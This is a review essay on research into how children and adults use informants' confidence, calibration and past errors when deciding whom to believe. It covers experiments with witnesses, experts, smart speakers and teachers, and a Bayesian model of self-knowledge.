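One result from the 2014 experiment fits less well. Of the 48 children who had seen no history, 37 said the confident woman was "smarter", which sounds like a judgement of the person. But the experimenter asked this just after the children had watched the two women disagree, so the children may have been describing how the women came across in that disagreement.

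### Presumed accurate until proven otherwise

Older children do seem to draw conclusions about the person. *Children presume confident informants will be accurate (until proven otherwise)* (Fobert, Varin and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with children aged three to eight. The researchers asked children what kind of answer they expected from each speaker, rather than whose answer they believed. Fobert's doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues* (2024), also describes the experiments.

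In the first experiment, 84 children watched a confident woman and a hesitant woman name pictures that the children could not see. The experimenter then showed them cards with labels that one of the women had supposedly written, and the children guessed which one. Some labels were right ("plane" beside a plane) and some were wrong ("pen" beside a flower).

Children aged six to eight credited the confident woman with 66% of the correct labels and 40% of the incorrect ones. Three- to five-year-olds credited her with 58% and 52%, neither reliably different from guessing. When the experimenter asked about the women directly, the older children thought the confident one knew more words, but not that she knew more facts, had more skills or was kinder. The presumption in the article's title therefore applies only to the older children, and fairly narrowly.

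In the second experiment, 87 other children could see the pictures as the women named them. The confident woman was now wrong four times out of five, and the hesitant one was always right. The older children credited the confident woman with only 23% of the correct labels and 86% of the incorrect ones. Her confidence had given her an advantage of 26 percentage points in the first experiment, but seeing her mistakes put her at a disadvantage of 63 points, even though she still sounded sure. These children also thought the hesitant woman was kinder and knew more words and facts.

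The younger group credited the confident woman with 61% of the incorrect labels, but this varied by age. The 13 five-year-olds credited her with 83% of the incorrect labels and 23% of the correct ones, much like the older children, while the three- and four-year-olds were close to guessing. These figures are rough because there were so few children of each age, but they suggest a change at around the fifth birthday, which is also when the children in the 2014 experiment began to favour accuracy over confidence.

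The agreement between these studies is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Patricia Brosseau-Liard co-wrote the 2014 study, both studies led by Juteau and the article led by Fobert, and the experiments use similar videos and scripts.

### Settling between two answers

All of these experiments make children choose one speaker or the other. In everyday disagreements, the truth may lie between the two speakers' answers, and a listener can use their confidence to decide how much weight to give each answer. If one person confidently guesses that a jar holds 45 marbles and another hesitantly guesses 25, a sensible estimate might be 40.

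In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025) had 92 children aged five to ten help a detective identify a monster that had broken the rules. On each trial, the children saw a line-up of four suspects that differed only in one feature, such as ear size or the number of spots on their stomachs. Two witnesses then said which suspect had done it. When they disagreed, one suspect was always between the two they had picked, so the children could choose a middle answer. A confident witness said "I remember!" and spoke quickly and loudly, while a hesitant one said "I don't remember" and spoke slowly, quietly and with a rising tone.

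When the witnesses disagreed but sounded equally sure or equally unsure, children aged eight to ten chose the suspect in the middle 48% of the time. Children aged five to seven did so 23% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four suspects. Baer and colleagues estimate that from about age 8.4, children choose the middle suspect more often than chance.

When one witness sounded surer than the other, the younger group chose that witness's suspect 54% of the time and the older group 60%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the children had four options. The younger children chose the middle suspect on 16% of these trials, so they chose the hesitant witness's suspect on at most 30%. The confident witness's suspect therefore made up at least 64% of their choices that agreed with either witness. The same calculation gives at least 81%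 for the older children.

Confidence had a stronger effect here than in most of the experiments with younger children. This may be partly because the hesitant witnesses said they did not remember, which is a good reason to doubt them however they sound. Age may also matter, since the difference between the witnesses seems to have swayed the older children more than the younger ones.

Baer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that children weigh each person's belief by how certain that person is. The results also fit a simpler rule, in which children believe the more confident witness and choose the middle if neither is more confident. A line-up with several suspects between the two accused would help distinguish the two explanations, because children who were weighing the testimony should choose one nearer to the confident witness's suspect. Baer and colleagues themselves suggest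 using more than one midpoint in future studies.

Their witnesses had no track records, so the experiment does not show whether children would still favour a confident witness who had been wrong before. In their discussion, Baer and colleagues say that people trust confident informants who are sometimes wrong over hesitant ones who are always right, citing the 2014 experiment among their evidence. But the children in that experiment sided more often with the hesitant woman who had been right.

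## Can learners tell justified confidence from overconfidence?

Adults can usually tell justified confidence from overconfidence. When two people have made the same mistake, adults trust the one who admitted being unsure more than the one who sounded certain. Young children often trust the two equally or still favour the one who sounded certain, although experiments have found different ages at which this changes.

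A speaker's confidence helps a listener only if it rises and falls with the speaker's knowledge. Suppose Ann and Beth each know the answers to 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guess the rest, so each gets about 75 right. Ann sounds certain every time, so a listener can't tell which answers she knows, and any answer she gives has a 75% chance of being right. Beth sounds certain only when she knows, so her confident answers are always right, and when she hesitates, the listener can ask someone else. Beth is well calibrated, which makes her more useful than Ann even though they have the same track record.

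To test whether learners notice calibration, researchers have to compare speakers who are equally accurate. But in the experiments that set confidence against accuracy, the confident speaker was wrong more often than the hesitant one, so a child could reject her for her errors without considering whether she should have been so sure.

### Witnesses who make the same mistake

The first evidence came from adults judging witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) had people choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they believed.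 They argue that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well a particular witness's confidence matches the facts.

Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, compared adults with children aged five and six. In their story, someone has hit a ball through a window. One witness says she knows that it was sunny, that the ball was red and that Tyler hit it. The other is sure that it was sunny and that Kenny hit the ball, but thinks "maybe" the ball was blue. At first, both adults and children tended to believe the witness who was sure of everything.

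The experimenter then revealed that it had been sunny but the ball was white. Both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the ball, but only one had been sure of the wrong colour. Adults now favoured the witness who had hedged. The children still favoured the one who had been sure throughout, and a follow-up experiment about learning new words gave the same result.

Adults lost their advantage when they had to do a second task while judging the witnesses. Like the children, they then preferred the witness who had been the most confident overall. To discount overconfidence, a listener has to remember and combine what each witness said, how sure she sounded and what turned out to be true, and a distracted adult may remember only who sounded surest.

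### Confident about a closed box

In *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) found signs that children notice overconfidence earlier. In their first experiment, 502 children aged 3 to 12 watched a man ask two women what was in four covered boxes. One woman always answered confidently and the other hesitantly. For some children, both women had looked inside, so the confident woman had good reason to be sure. For the rest, neither woman had looked, and the experimenter told the children that both had answered wrongly. Both women then looked at unfamiliar animals and confidently gave them different names.

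Children aged five and six chose the previously confident woman on 57% of trials if she had looked in the boxes and 48% if she had not. The gap was smaller from age seven (55% and 51%), and there was no reliable gap at ages three and four (53% and 51%). The gap was larger when children judged which woman was smarter. About 72% of those who knew that both women had looked thought the confident one was smarter, compared with 54% of those who knew that neither had. Birch and colleagues estimate that this difference appears at about 4.8 years.

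No age group clearly preferred the hesitant woman as an informant, even when she had been right to hesitate. Two further experiments explored this further, with both women acting equally confident or equally hesitant but only one seeing inside the boxes. When both were confident, on 58% of later trials 84 children aged four to eight chose the woman who had looked, and 73% of the children called her smarter. When both were hesitant, the woman who had not looked was better calibrated, since she had good reason to be unsure. The 76 children in this experiment, aged five to eight, chose her on about 47% of later trials, no different from guessing. Birch and colleagues conclude that children recognise unjustified confidence by about age four, but do not recognise justified hesitation until some time after eight.

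However, these children may have been judging accuracy rather than calibration. If both women are confident and only one has looked in the boxes, the one who looked is more likely to have been right, which is reason enough to prefer her later. In the first experiment, children who heard that both women were wrong had no accuracy-based reason to prefer either, and they chose the two about equally often. If children prefer accuracy, they should also favour the hesitant woman who had looked over the hesitant woman who had not. They did so on about 53% of trials, which is close to chance but not far from the 58% for the confident pair.

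Birch and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their results differ from those of Tenney and colleagues. The children in their study saw four examples of good or bad calibration instead of one. They could also judge each answer as they heard it, whereas the children in the witness study had to reinterpret what the witnesses had said earlier. Five-year-olds can sometimes do this, though, since the children Schütte and colleagues tested could use later evidence of a speaker's accuracy to reassess a word they had already heard.

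An experiment by Huh and colleagues, summarised by Birch and colleagues, avoids some of these problems because it did not rely on past errors. Preschoolers heard a confident speaker and a cautious one recommend different ice-cream shops. They trusted the confident speaker when both were well informed, but showed no preference when both were only partly informed. So preschoolers can consider whether a speaker currently has grounds for confidence. Using a speaker's earlier overconfidence to judge a later claim is an additional skill, which this experiment did not test.

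### Answers nobody could know

A listener can sometimes recognise overconfidence without knowing the right answer, when the question is one that nobody could answer precisely. Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015), in *The better part of not knowing*, showed children and adults pairs of supposed experts answering questions. Some questions had knowable answers, such as the number of keys on a piano, while others did not, such as the number of leaves in Yellowstone National Park. One expert always gave an exact number, while the other said, "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely." Participants had to choose the better expert.

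On the unanswerable questions, adults chose the expert who admitted ignorance 90% of the time. Kindergartners did so 28% of the time and first graders 27%, so both groups usually preferred the expert with the impossible number. The figure rose to 47% among second and third graders and 74% among fourth to sixth graders. The journal version of *The better part of not knowing* (2016) reports the same pattern for predictions about the future.

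The younger children could tell that the unanswerable questions were harder. In a second experiment, Kominsky and colleagues first asked children to rate how difficult it would be to find out various facts, on a scale from 1 to 900. Five- and six-year-olds gave the unanswerable questions an average of 557 and the answerable ones 371. Yet when they then judged experts on very similar questions, only 24% of their choices were for the expert who admitted ignorance. When the analysis controlled for age, children's difficulty ratings did not predict their choices. Kominsky and colleagues suspect that young children struggle to combine what they know about the question with how confident the expert sounds.

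It is less clear what the older children understood. Birch and colleagues point out that a nine-year-old might choose the expert who says "I don't know" only to avoid the one who gives an absurd number, without valuing the admission itself. The modest expert also gave a correct reason for not knowing, so the result may not extend to someone who just says "I don't know".

Children respond to machines in much the same way. In *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?* (2025), Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues repeated the test with 124 children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents, using smart speakers in place of experts. From age eight, children mostly preferred the speaker that admitted ignorance when the question was about the future, but they did so only from age ten when it asked for a count that was impossible to make. Children familiar with smart speakers were more likely to accept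 exact answers to unanswerable questions, particularly at older ages.

### What one mistake should tell a listener

Two other experiments with four-year-olds seem to conflict on whether children trust a speaker less after a confident mistake than after an admission of ignorance or uncertainty. Kushnir and Koenig (2017), in *What I don't know won't hurt you*, found that children would believe someone who had earlier professed ignorance, but not someone who had been confidently wrong. Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *Children's causal inferences from conflicting testimony and observations*, found that children did not reliably trust a confidently wrong informant less than one who had guessed wrongly and admitted to guessing. These results are compatible if children count only errors, which include wrong guesses but not saying "I don't know."

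In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (2026), Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues built a mathematical model of what a listener should conclude from each kind of mistake. In their task, an informant says which of two blocks makes a machine play music. The listener hears her answer and how sure she is, then sees what the blocks do, and has to infer what she knows. The model describes the informant with five variables.

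| Variable | What it stands for | How the model treats it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Whether she knows about this sort of thing | Stays the same from one block to the next |
| Specific knowledge | Whether she knows about this particular block | Likely if she has general knowledge, unlikely if she does not |
| Self-knowledge | Whether she can tell what she knows from what she does not | Stays the same from one block to the next |
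| Report | What she says about the block | Nearly always right if she knows, right half the time if she does not |
| Stated certainty | Whether she says she knows or is guessing | Matches her specific knowledge, apart from slips, if she has self-knowledge, and is random if she does not |

The listener reasons backwards from what she says and what the blocks do, using Bayes' rule:

P(G, S | D) ∝ P(G) × P(S) × L₁ × L₂ × …

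G is general knowledge, S is self-knowledge and D is everything the listener has seen and heard. P(G) and P(S) are the listener's starting beliefs about how common each is. Each L is the probability of what the listener observed about one block, if the informant had that combination of general knowledge and self-knowledge. The listener calculates it by adding up the probabilities for every combination of whether the block works and whether the informant knows about it. The resulting beliefs about the informant determine how far to trust her next claim.

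A simplified example that leaves out general knowledge shows how much one mistake can matter. The informant has a 0.5 chance of knowing each answer, regardless of what she knew before, and guesses between two options when she doesn't know. The listener starts with a 0.80 probability that she has self-knowledge. Her reports and her statements of certainty each contain slips 1% of the time.

She now gives a confident answer that turns out to be wrong. If she has self-knowledge, this can happen only through a slip. Either she knew the answer but misreported it (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99), or she guessed wrongly and mistakenly said she was sure (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01), for a total probability of about 0.0075. If she lacks self-knowledge, she is wrong 25.5% of the time and sounds sure half the time whether or not she is right, which gives 0.1275. Multiplying by the starting probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 gives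 about 0.006 and 0.0255. The probability that she has self-knowledge is therefore 0.006 / 0.0315, or about 0.19.

If she had said she was guessing, the same wrong answer would have had a probability of about 0.25 if she had self-knowledge and 0.1275 if she did not. The listener's belief that she has self-knowledge would have risen to about 0.89.

This affects how much the listener should trust her next confident answer. That answer is right 98.5% of the time if she has self-knowledge and 74.5% of the time if she does not. The last column of the table averages these two figures, weighted by how likely the listener thinks it is that she has self-knowledge.

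| What the listener has observed | Probability that she has self-knowledge | Probability that her next confident answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One confident error | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| One hedged error | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| One confident answer, never checked | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The listener trusts the informant slightly more after the hedged error only because the example ignores the informant's general knowledge of the subject. In the full model, any error is also a sign that the informant may not know much about the subject.

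### Which version fits which age

Gelpí and colleagues compared the full model with three reduced versions, which leave out general knowledge, self-knowledge or both. Without general knowledge, the listener cannot use an informant's mistake about one block to judge what the informant knows about the next. Without self-knowledge, the listener assumes that, apart from slips, people claim to know only when they do, and so has no reason to lose more trust after a confident error than after a hedged one.

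In the first experiment, 296 US adults heard an informant endorse one of two blocks, saying either that she knew or that she was guessing. Before seeing the blocks tested, 97% chose the endorsed block if she said she knew and 79% if she said she was guessing. They then saw evidence against her, which was stronger for some participants than for others. In the stronger version, her block failed all six times and the other worked every time. In the weaker version, her block worked on two of six attempts and the other on two of three, a result that could have been bad luck. The informant then returned with two new blocks and said she knew which was better.

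After the clear evidence, the odds that adults followed her new advice were 0.36 times as high when she had been confident the first time as when she had been guessing. After the ambiguous evidence, there was no clear difference. The full model predicts this, because a confident claim that might still be true is not good evidence of overconfidence. The best-fitting values for the adults' choices included a 0.80 prior chance of self-knowledge and a 1% rate of slips in stated certainty, the same figures used in the worked example.

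The second experiment, in which 277 adults rated the blocks from 0 to 10, added cases where the informant turned out to be right. Her earlier confidence lowered the ratings of her next choice if she had been wrong, but made no difference if she had been right. When she had only been guessing, being wrong rather than right barely lowered those ratings.

The third experiment tested 118 three-year-olds with real blocks and a real machine. Of those who saw no evidence, 85% chose the block the informant had endorsed, compared with 19% of those who saw it do worse than the other block. But when the same informant confidently recommended a new block, 80% followed her, and whether she had earlier claimed to know or admitted to guessing made no clear difference. These children believed the evidence about the first pair of blocks without becoming much more wary of the person who had been wrong about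 them.

The last two experiments made the contrast more obvious by using two informants. Both endorsed the same block, which failed, and then confidently disagreed about a new pair. In the fourth experiment, with 101 adults, when one informant had claimed to know and the other had admitted to guessing, adults favoured the one who had guessed by odds of 2.35 to 1, or about 70% of choices. When both had claimed to know, adults split about evenly. In the fifth, the 49 four-year-olds who saw the mistake split about evenly between the informant who had claimed to know and the one who had admitted to guessing. The plausible range for their preference ran from 41% to 68%, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

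The table shows which version of the model best fitted each set of choices, including the earlier data from Bridgers and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the reported statistics, shows how many times better that version fits than the next-best one, after a penalty for complexity.

| Participants | Best-fitting version | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, first experiment | Full model | Over 2 million to 1 |
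| Adults, second experiment | Full model | Over 3 billion to 1 |
| Three-year-olds, third experiment | Without self-knowledge | 1.4 to 1 |
| Four-year-olds, Bridgers and colleagues | Without self-knowledge | 3.3 to 1 |
| Adults, fourth experiment | Full model | 2.5 to 1 from ratings alone, 32 to 1 with a final choice added |
| Four-year-olds, fifth experiment | Without either | 41 to 1 |

The adult results are convincing, particularly because Gelpí and colleagues used the values from the first experiment to predict the other two. The case that young children track accuracy but not calibration is weaker. For three-year-olds, the best version is almost tied with one in which they do not track accuracy either. For four-year-olds in the earlier data, the best version leads its nearest rival, the full model, by 3.3 to 1, which only just passes the threshold Gelpí and colleagues set for meaningful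 evidence. The fifth experiment favours a version in which four-year-olds do not even track accuracy, which contradicts much other research. Gelpí and colleagues think this happened because all four versions made similar predictions for that task.

If young children do ignore calibration, they may do so because they treat confidence as a sign of what someone knows at that moment, as Juteau and colleagues found. A child who does this would see overconfidence about one pair of blocks as irrelevant to the next pair. Another possible reason is that children have trouble thinking about a person who believes she knows something but does not.

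In four studies, Baer, Malik and Odic (2021), *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, tested whether children who are good at judging their own certainty are also better at judging other people's accuracy. Children chose which of two questions about the sizes of shapes they felt surer of answering, and which of two people was the more reliable judge of size. The two abilities were not consistently correlated, even though both tasks involved comparing sizes. The studies didn't test how well children judge other people's calibration, which could still be linked to judging their own certainty.

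### Errors that nobody discovers

A listener can learn from a confident error only after discovering it. In the worked example, if the listener never checks a confident answer, the probability that the informant has self-knowledge stays at 0.80, because informants with and without self-knowledge sound sure equally often. The listener still expects the informant's confident answers to be right 94% of the time, even if the last one was wrong.

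In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants discovered the error, either by revealing that the ball was white or by letting them watch the machine stay silent. Outside the laboratory, a listener may never discover the error, or may discover it long after forgetting how sure the speaker sounded. A listener could instead notice that the speaker could not have known, as with the closed boxes and the leaves in Yellowstone. But someone who relies on a speaker because the subject is unfamiliar will often be unable to recognize the error or judge what the speaker could have known.

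## How often do children accept an adult's or teacher's error?

Children accept an adult's error almost every time in some experiments and almost never in others. Many three-year-olds go on believing an adult who has already misled them seven times about where a sticker is. Seven-year-olds hardly ever accept their own teacher's wrong answer about what to call the sound a dog makes. In most of these experiments, the children could discover the error because they had seen the truth, already knew it, or found it out after each answer.

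### Following an adult to the wrong place

In the sticker experiment in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She promised that the child could keep the sticker if they found it on the first try, then said it was under the empty cup, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Of the 16 three-year-olds who heard these false statements, nine never found the sticker in eight rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*. A child who picked cups at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of failing every round, so these nine were almost certainly doing what the adult said.

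The children who saw an arrow on the empty cup soon stopped being fooled, but they had also started with a reason to believe the adult. In an earlier game, the arrow had marked a cup with a toy inside. All of them searched the empty cup in the first round of the misleading game. In a University of Virginia news release, Jaswal describes children's trust in speech as a shortcut that spares them from evaluating everything people say. In a second study, the adult misled children more often when they could both see and hear her than when they could only hear her, so seeing the speaker seems to strengthen this trust.

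However, the children who saw the arrow may still have trusted the adult. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* points out that a child who sees a misleading signal can keep trusting the person and change their mind about what the signal means. A child could decide that the arrow marks the empty cup, but "it's under the yellow one" is hard to reinterpret. The same article describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which nobody said where the sticker was. Over ten rounds, three-year-olds were more likely to keep searching under an empty bowl if the experimenter pointed to it than if she put a marker on it. So children's persistent trust extends at least to pointing, which is also a familiar way of telling someone something.

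It is also possible that young children recognize when an adult is misleading them but cannot act on it. Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013), in *Young children's trust in overtly misleading advice*, proposed that their main difficulty is rejecting another person's specific directions, not doing the opposite of what a cue indicates. The arrow result fits this proposal, since those children had no trouble learning to do the opposite of what the arrow indicated.

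Seeing an informant lie does not help three-year-olds much either. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* describes an experiment by Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011) in which children watched a video of either a "helper" or a "tricker" who lied, and that person then told them which of two boxes to choose. Three-year-olds took the helper's advice 94% of the time and the tricker's 91% of the time. Four-year-olds could identify the tricker as a liar but often took the advice anyway, and only five-year-olds applied what they had learned to their own game. The older children also trusted helpers less, taking their advice 68% of the time at age four and 60% at age five, so some of their apparently better judgement may be a general reluctance to take advice.

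In these games, the child could rely only on the adult's claim and how accurate the adult's earlier claims had been. Toddlers will also believe an adult over what they have seen themselves. *Testimony Bias Lingers Across Development Under Uncertainty* (Plate, Shutts and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Jaswal (2010) in which two- and three-year-olds watched a ball drop into an unfamiliar apparatus and saw where it ended up. The children named the right place when no adult made a claim, but overwhelmingly chose a different place when an adult named it.

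Children of two and a half believed the adult even when they had an incentive to ignore her. They were more sceptical if they could see that she was wrong as she spoke, or if they had gathered some evidence for their own belief before she contradicted it. A toddler who has glimpsed a ball only once may not be very sure where it went.

### Advice that is right half the time

Few real advisers are wrong every time, and most advise people older than three. Plate and colleagues gave 102 children aged four to nine a computer game in which a gold coin lay behind one of eight rocks. Over 200 rounds, the coin was behind the fifth rock 70% of the time, behind the fourth and sixth rocks 10% of the time each, and behind the third and seventh 5% of the time each. Nobody told the children these odds, but they saw where the coin was after every choice.

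Before each choice, a pointing hand on the screen showed the suggestion of a person the child had just met. The experimenter told the child that this person had played once before and was now playing in another room. The researchers had actually set the suggestions in advance to be right 90% of the time for some children, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

In a second experiment, 89 other children saw a patch of pixels instead of the hand. The experimenter said that these "funny shapes" came from the computer and that she wasn't sure why they were showing up. The table shows how often the children chose the rock that the hand or the pixels indicated.

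| How often the suggestion was right | Agreement with a person | Agreement with a computer glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 19% |
| 50% | 65% | 52% |
| 90% | 92% | 86% |

Following the person was a good strategy only when she was right 90% of the time. When she was right half the time, always following her would find the coin in 50% of rounds, while always choosing the fifth rock would find it in 70%. Yet half the children in this group made choices that best fitted simply following her. Only 21% of the children who saw equally unreliable pixels followed them in this way. The children agreed with the person no less often late in the game than at the start.

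These percentages count agreement with both right and wrong suggestions, so they give only a minimum for how often children accepted errors. Children agreed with an average of 65 out of 100 suggestions from the person who was right half the time. Even if they accepted all 50 correct suggestions, they must also have accepted 15 of the 50 wrong ones, or 30%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 4% for the pixels.

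Some of this agreement will be coincidence, because a child who ignores the hand will sometimes choose the same rock anyway. Coincidence matters most when the suggestions were nearly always wrong. Plate and colleagues interpret the 21% agreement in that row as bias towards testimony, because only 10% of the suggestions were right, about half that figure. But children agreed with the glitch almost as often, so trust in a person can explain little of the difference between the two figures.

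Older children relied less on uncertain advice, although age made no clear difference to how often children agreed with the adviser overall. Plate and colleagues modelled each child's choices as a mixture of following the adviser and choosing each rock about as often as it had led to a reward. When the adviser was right half the time, the share attributed to following her fell by about five percentage points with each year of age. It did not change with age when she was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In those groups, even the youngest children could tell whether she was worth following.

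The glitch experiment is less conclusive about whether the adviser has to be human. The experimenter introduced the person as someone who would make suggestions and the pixels as something unexplained. Children may have discounted the pixels because nobody had presented them as advice. A computer that offered suggestions would be a fairer comparison.

In a third experiment, with 129 children, the adviser's accuracy switched halfway through, either from 90% to 10% or from 10% to 90%. Most children changed their strategy accordingly. After a good adviser became bad, 68% made choices that best fitted going by the coins, and after a bad adviser became good, 80% followed her. The younger children seemed to hold on longer to their first impression, good or bad, but the effect was small and there was no glitch version for comparison. So children of this age can abandon a clearly bad adviser, but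 one who is wrong half the time gives them less reason to do so in any one stretch of the game.

### Three adults and the wrong line

Corriveau and Harris (2010), in *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, tested how preschoolers respond when several adults make the same mistake. They adapted an experiment by the social psychologist Solomon Asch, in which adults judged the lengths of lines after hearing a unanimous group give a wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the group on about a third of trials.

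Corriveau and Harris ran two experiments with 80 children aged three and four. The children first pointed to the longest of three strips of foam board, and all of them were right every time. They then watched films of three women who all pointed to the same wrong strip, which was 10% or 20% shorter than the longest. After each film, the experimenter said, "They pointed to this line. What line do you think is big?"

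The children chose the women's strip on 20% of trials in the first experiment and 26% in the second. They never chose the third strip, so these were not careless mistakes. Three- and four-year-olds did not differ reliably, and both deferred less as the trials went on, perhaps because they were losing trust in the women. Most children still sided with what they saw. Eight of the 80 deferred on all four trials and made nearly half of all the deferential choices.

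Children who never deferred were more likely than the others to say that the women were not very good at the task, and were better at remembering which strip the women had chosen. When the others misremembered, they nearly always said the women had picked the longest strip. The experiment can't show whether these children forgot the error because they trusted the women, or trusted the women because they had not fully registered the error.

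Asian American children deferred more than Caucasian American children. Corriveau and Harris report rates of 40% and 18%, but the scores in their table give 31% (35 of 112 trials) and 18% (35 of 200). The difference was statistically significant only when they combined the two experiments, which together included just 28 Asian American children. They suggest that Asian American parents may emphasize respect for adults' authority more, and they recommend testing larger groups of children in Asian countries. Adults show a similar difference in Asch's task.

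The second experiment also tested whether the children believed what they had said. After each judgement, the experimenter showed the child a toy rabbit stuck on one side of a river, with a better sticker on the far side. The child had to choose a strip to make a bridge, and only the longest would reach across. All 40 children chose the longest strip every time, including the 41 times they had just called a shorter one the "big" one. Corriveau and Harris call this "respectful deference", meaning that the children agreed with the adults without changing their minds about the strips.

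But the bridge task differed from the line task in other ways. The child could compare the strips with the gap, and nobody had just pointed to a wrong strip for the bridge. Being asked again can also suggest to a child that the first answer was wrong. Still, if the women had convinced these children, at least a few should have chosen the wrong strip.

### A teacher's mistake about something familiar

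The women in the line task were strangers, whereas a child's own teacher has authority and usually a long record of being right. Guerrero and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, tested 57 seven-year-olds, 57 ten-year-olds and 57 university students in Spain. Each participant filled in a booklet of six questions. Every question came with two answers, one supposedly from the participant's real science teacher, shown with her photograph, and the other from a specialised website.

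Participants were unlikely to know the answers to the first two questions, which asked things like how many eyes a jellyfish has. The third was easy and asked what we call the sound made by dogs. For half of the participants, the teacher's answer was a made-up word like "cratting" and the website's was "barking". The other half saw the reverse. At least 96% of each age group chose the real word, whichever source had got it wrong. Two more hard questions then tested whether participants trusted a source less after its error.

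Making a mistake apparently did not make a source less likely to be chosen. Seven-year-olds and adults were about as likely to choose the teacher after she had made the mistake as after the website had. Ten-year-olds were more likely to choose the source that had been wrong.

Guerrero and colleagues suggest that participants may have excused the error because "cratting" could pass for an unusual word or a joke, whereas calling a spoon a duck makes no sense. In earlier work by the same group, preschoolers did not lose trust in a teacher who proposed an odd but workable use for a familiar object, such as serving salad from a toy bucket. Guerrero and colleagues also suggest that participants were judging the answers and paying little attention to who gave them. In previous studies, children asked to explain such choices often mentioned only the answer, saying, for example, that a thing must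 be a "reso" because it had "reso-like" features.

Pupils also have good reason to keep trusting a teacher after one mistake. If she has been right 95 times out of 100, another error lowers her record only from 95% to 94%. Five-year-olds lost much more trust in the teachers in the squeegee experiment, but those teachers misnamed four familiar objects in a row, on film. In the booklet, participants had only the researcher's word that their teacher had given such a strange answer, and some may not have believed it.

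The odd result for ten-year-olds may have a simpler cause. Guerrero and colleagues looked separately at participants who had chosen the same source, usually the teacher, on both of the first two questions. This group included only 20 seven-year-olds, 22 ten-year-olds and 31 adults. Among the ten-year-olds, 10 of the 11 whose preferred source then made the mistake chose it again on the next question, compared with 4 of the 11 whose preferred source had been right.

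A habit of varying their choices would produce the same pattern. Nearly everyone answered "barking", so children whose preferred source was right had just chosen it three times in a row and might have wanted to switch, while those whose preferred source was wrong had just chosen the other one. Most participants in the full sample did alternate between the sources.

The groups are so small that a few different choices would remove the effect. The test on all the ten-year-olds treated each child's two answers as if they came from separate children, which exaggerates how certain the result is. The experiment gives good evidence that people reject a teacher's error when they know the right answer, but weaker evidence about how much the error reduces their trust in her.

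### Why there is no average rate

The table lists the rates from these experiments and two from other research. Nurmsoo and colleagues report that when an adult misnamed an object, 94% of children supplied the right name. Corriveau and Harris describe an experiment by Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004) in which children saw an object's colour before it went into a box. A previously accurate informant then looked inside and named the wrong colour.

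| Experiment | Age | The error | How often children accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010) | 3 | An adult says the sticker is under the empty cup | 9 of 16 children, in all eight rounds |
| Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011) | 3 | A known tricker says which box to choose | 91% |
| Plate and colleagues | 4–9 | An adviser who is right half the time points to the wrong rock | At least 30% of wrong suggestions |
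| Corriveau and Harris, line task | 3–4 | Three adults choose a shorter strip | 23% of 320 judgements |
| Corriveau and Harris, bridge task | 3–4 | The same three adults, but the child needs the longest strip | 0 of 160 choices |
| Clément and colleagues (2004) | 3 and 4 | A previously accurate informant names the wrong colour | 11% of three-year-olds, 22% of four-year-olds |
| Guerrero and colleagues | 7 and 10 | The child's teacher or a website misnames a dog's bark | About 2% of children |
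| Review by Nurmsoo and colleagues | Young children | An adult misnames an object | At most 6% of children |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, partly because they count different things. In the line task alone, children deferred on 23% of trials, 44% of the children deferred at least once, and 10% deferred every time. In the sticker game, the share of children who deferred at least once would be 100%, because the adult fooled everyone in the first round.

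Age explains less of the variation than might appear from the table, because the older children had different tasks. Most three-year-olds in the sticker game never stopped believing the adult, but three-year-olds in the line task sided with the adults on only a quarter of trials. In the experiment with the coloured objects, four-year-olds accepted the error more often than three-year-olds.

What the children could see or remember probably matters more. In the line task, they could compare the strips as they answered. They had seen the coloured object, though it was out of sight when they answered, while in the sticker game they had only the results of earlier rounds. Children may defer more when the evidence is ambiguous. Corriveau and Harris describe work by Jaswal and Markman in which two-year-olds looked at a picture of an animal that was mostly fish with a few features of a bird. Left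 to themselves, the children said it lived in the water, but if an adult called it a bird, they said it lived in a nest. Believing the adult is sensible in that case, since she may know something about the animal that the child does not.

Other informants can raise or lower the rate. In the booklets, the word "barking" was printed beside "cratting", so children needed only to recognise the right answer. The adult in the sticker game was the only informant, and preschoolers in *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* were also willing to accept new names from a lone inaccurate speaker. An error can be harder to resist when several informants agree on it. In a study by Walker and Andrade (1996), 85% of preschoolers sided with three classmates who gave a wrong answer about lines, although Corriveau and Harris, who cite the study, doubt that the children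 understood the task.

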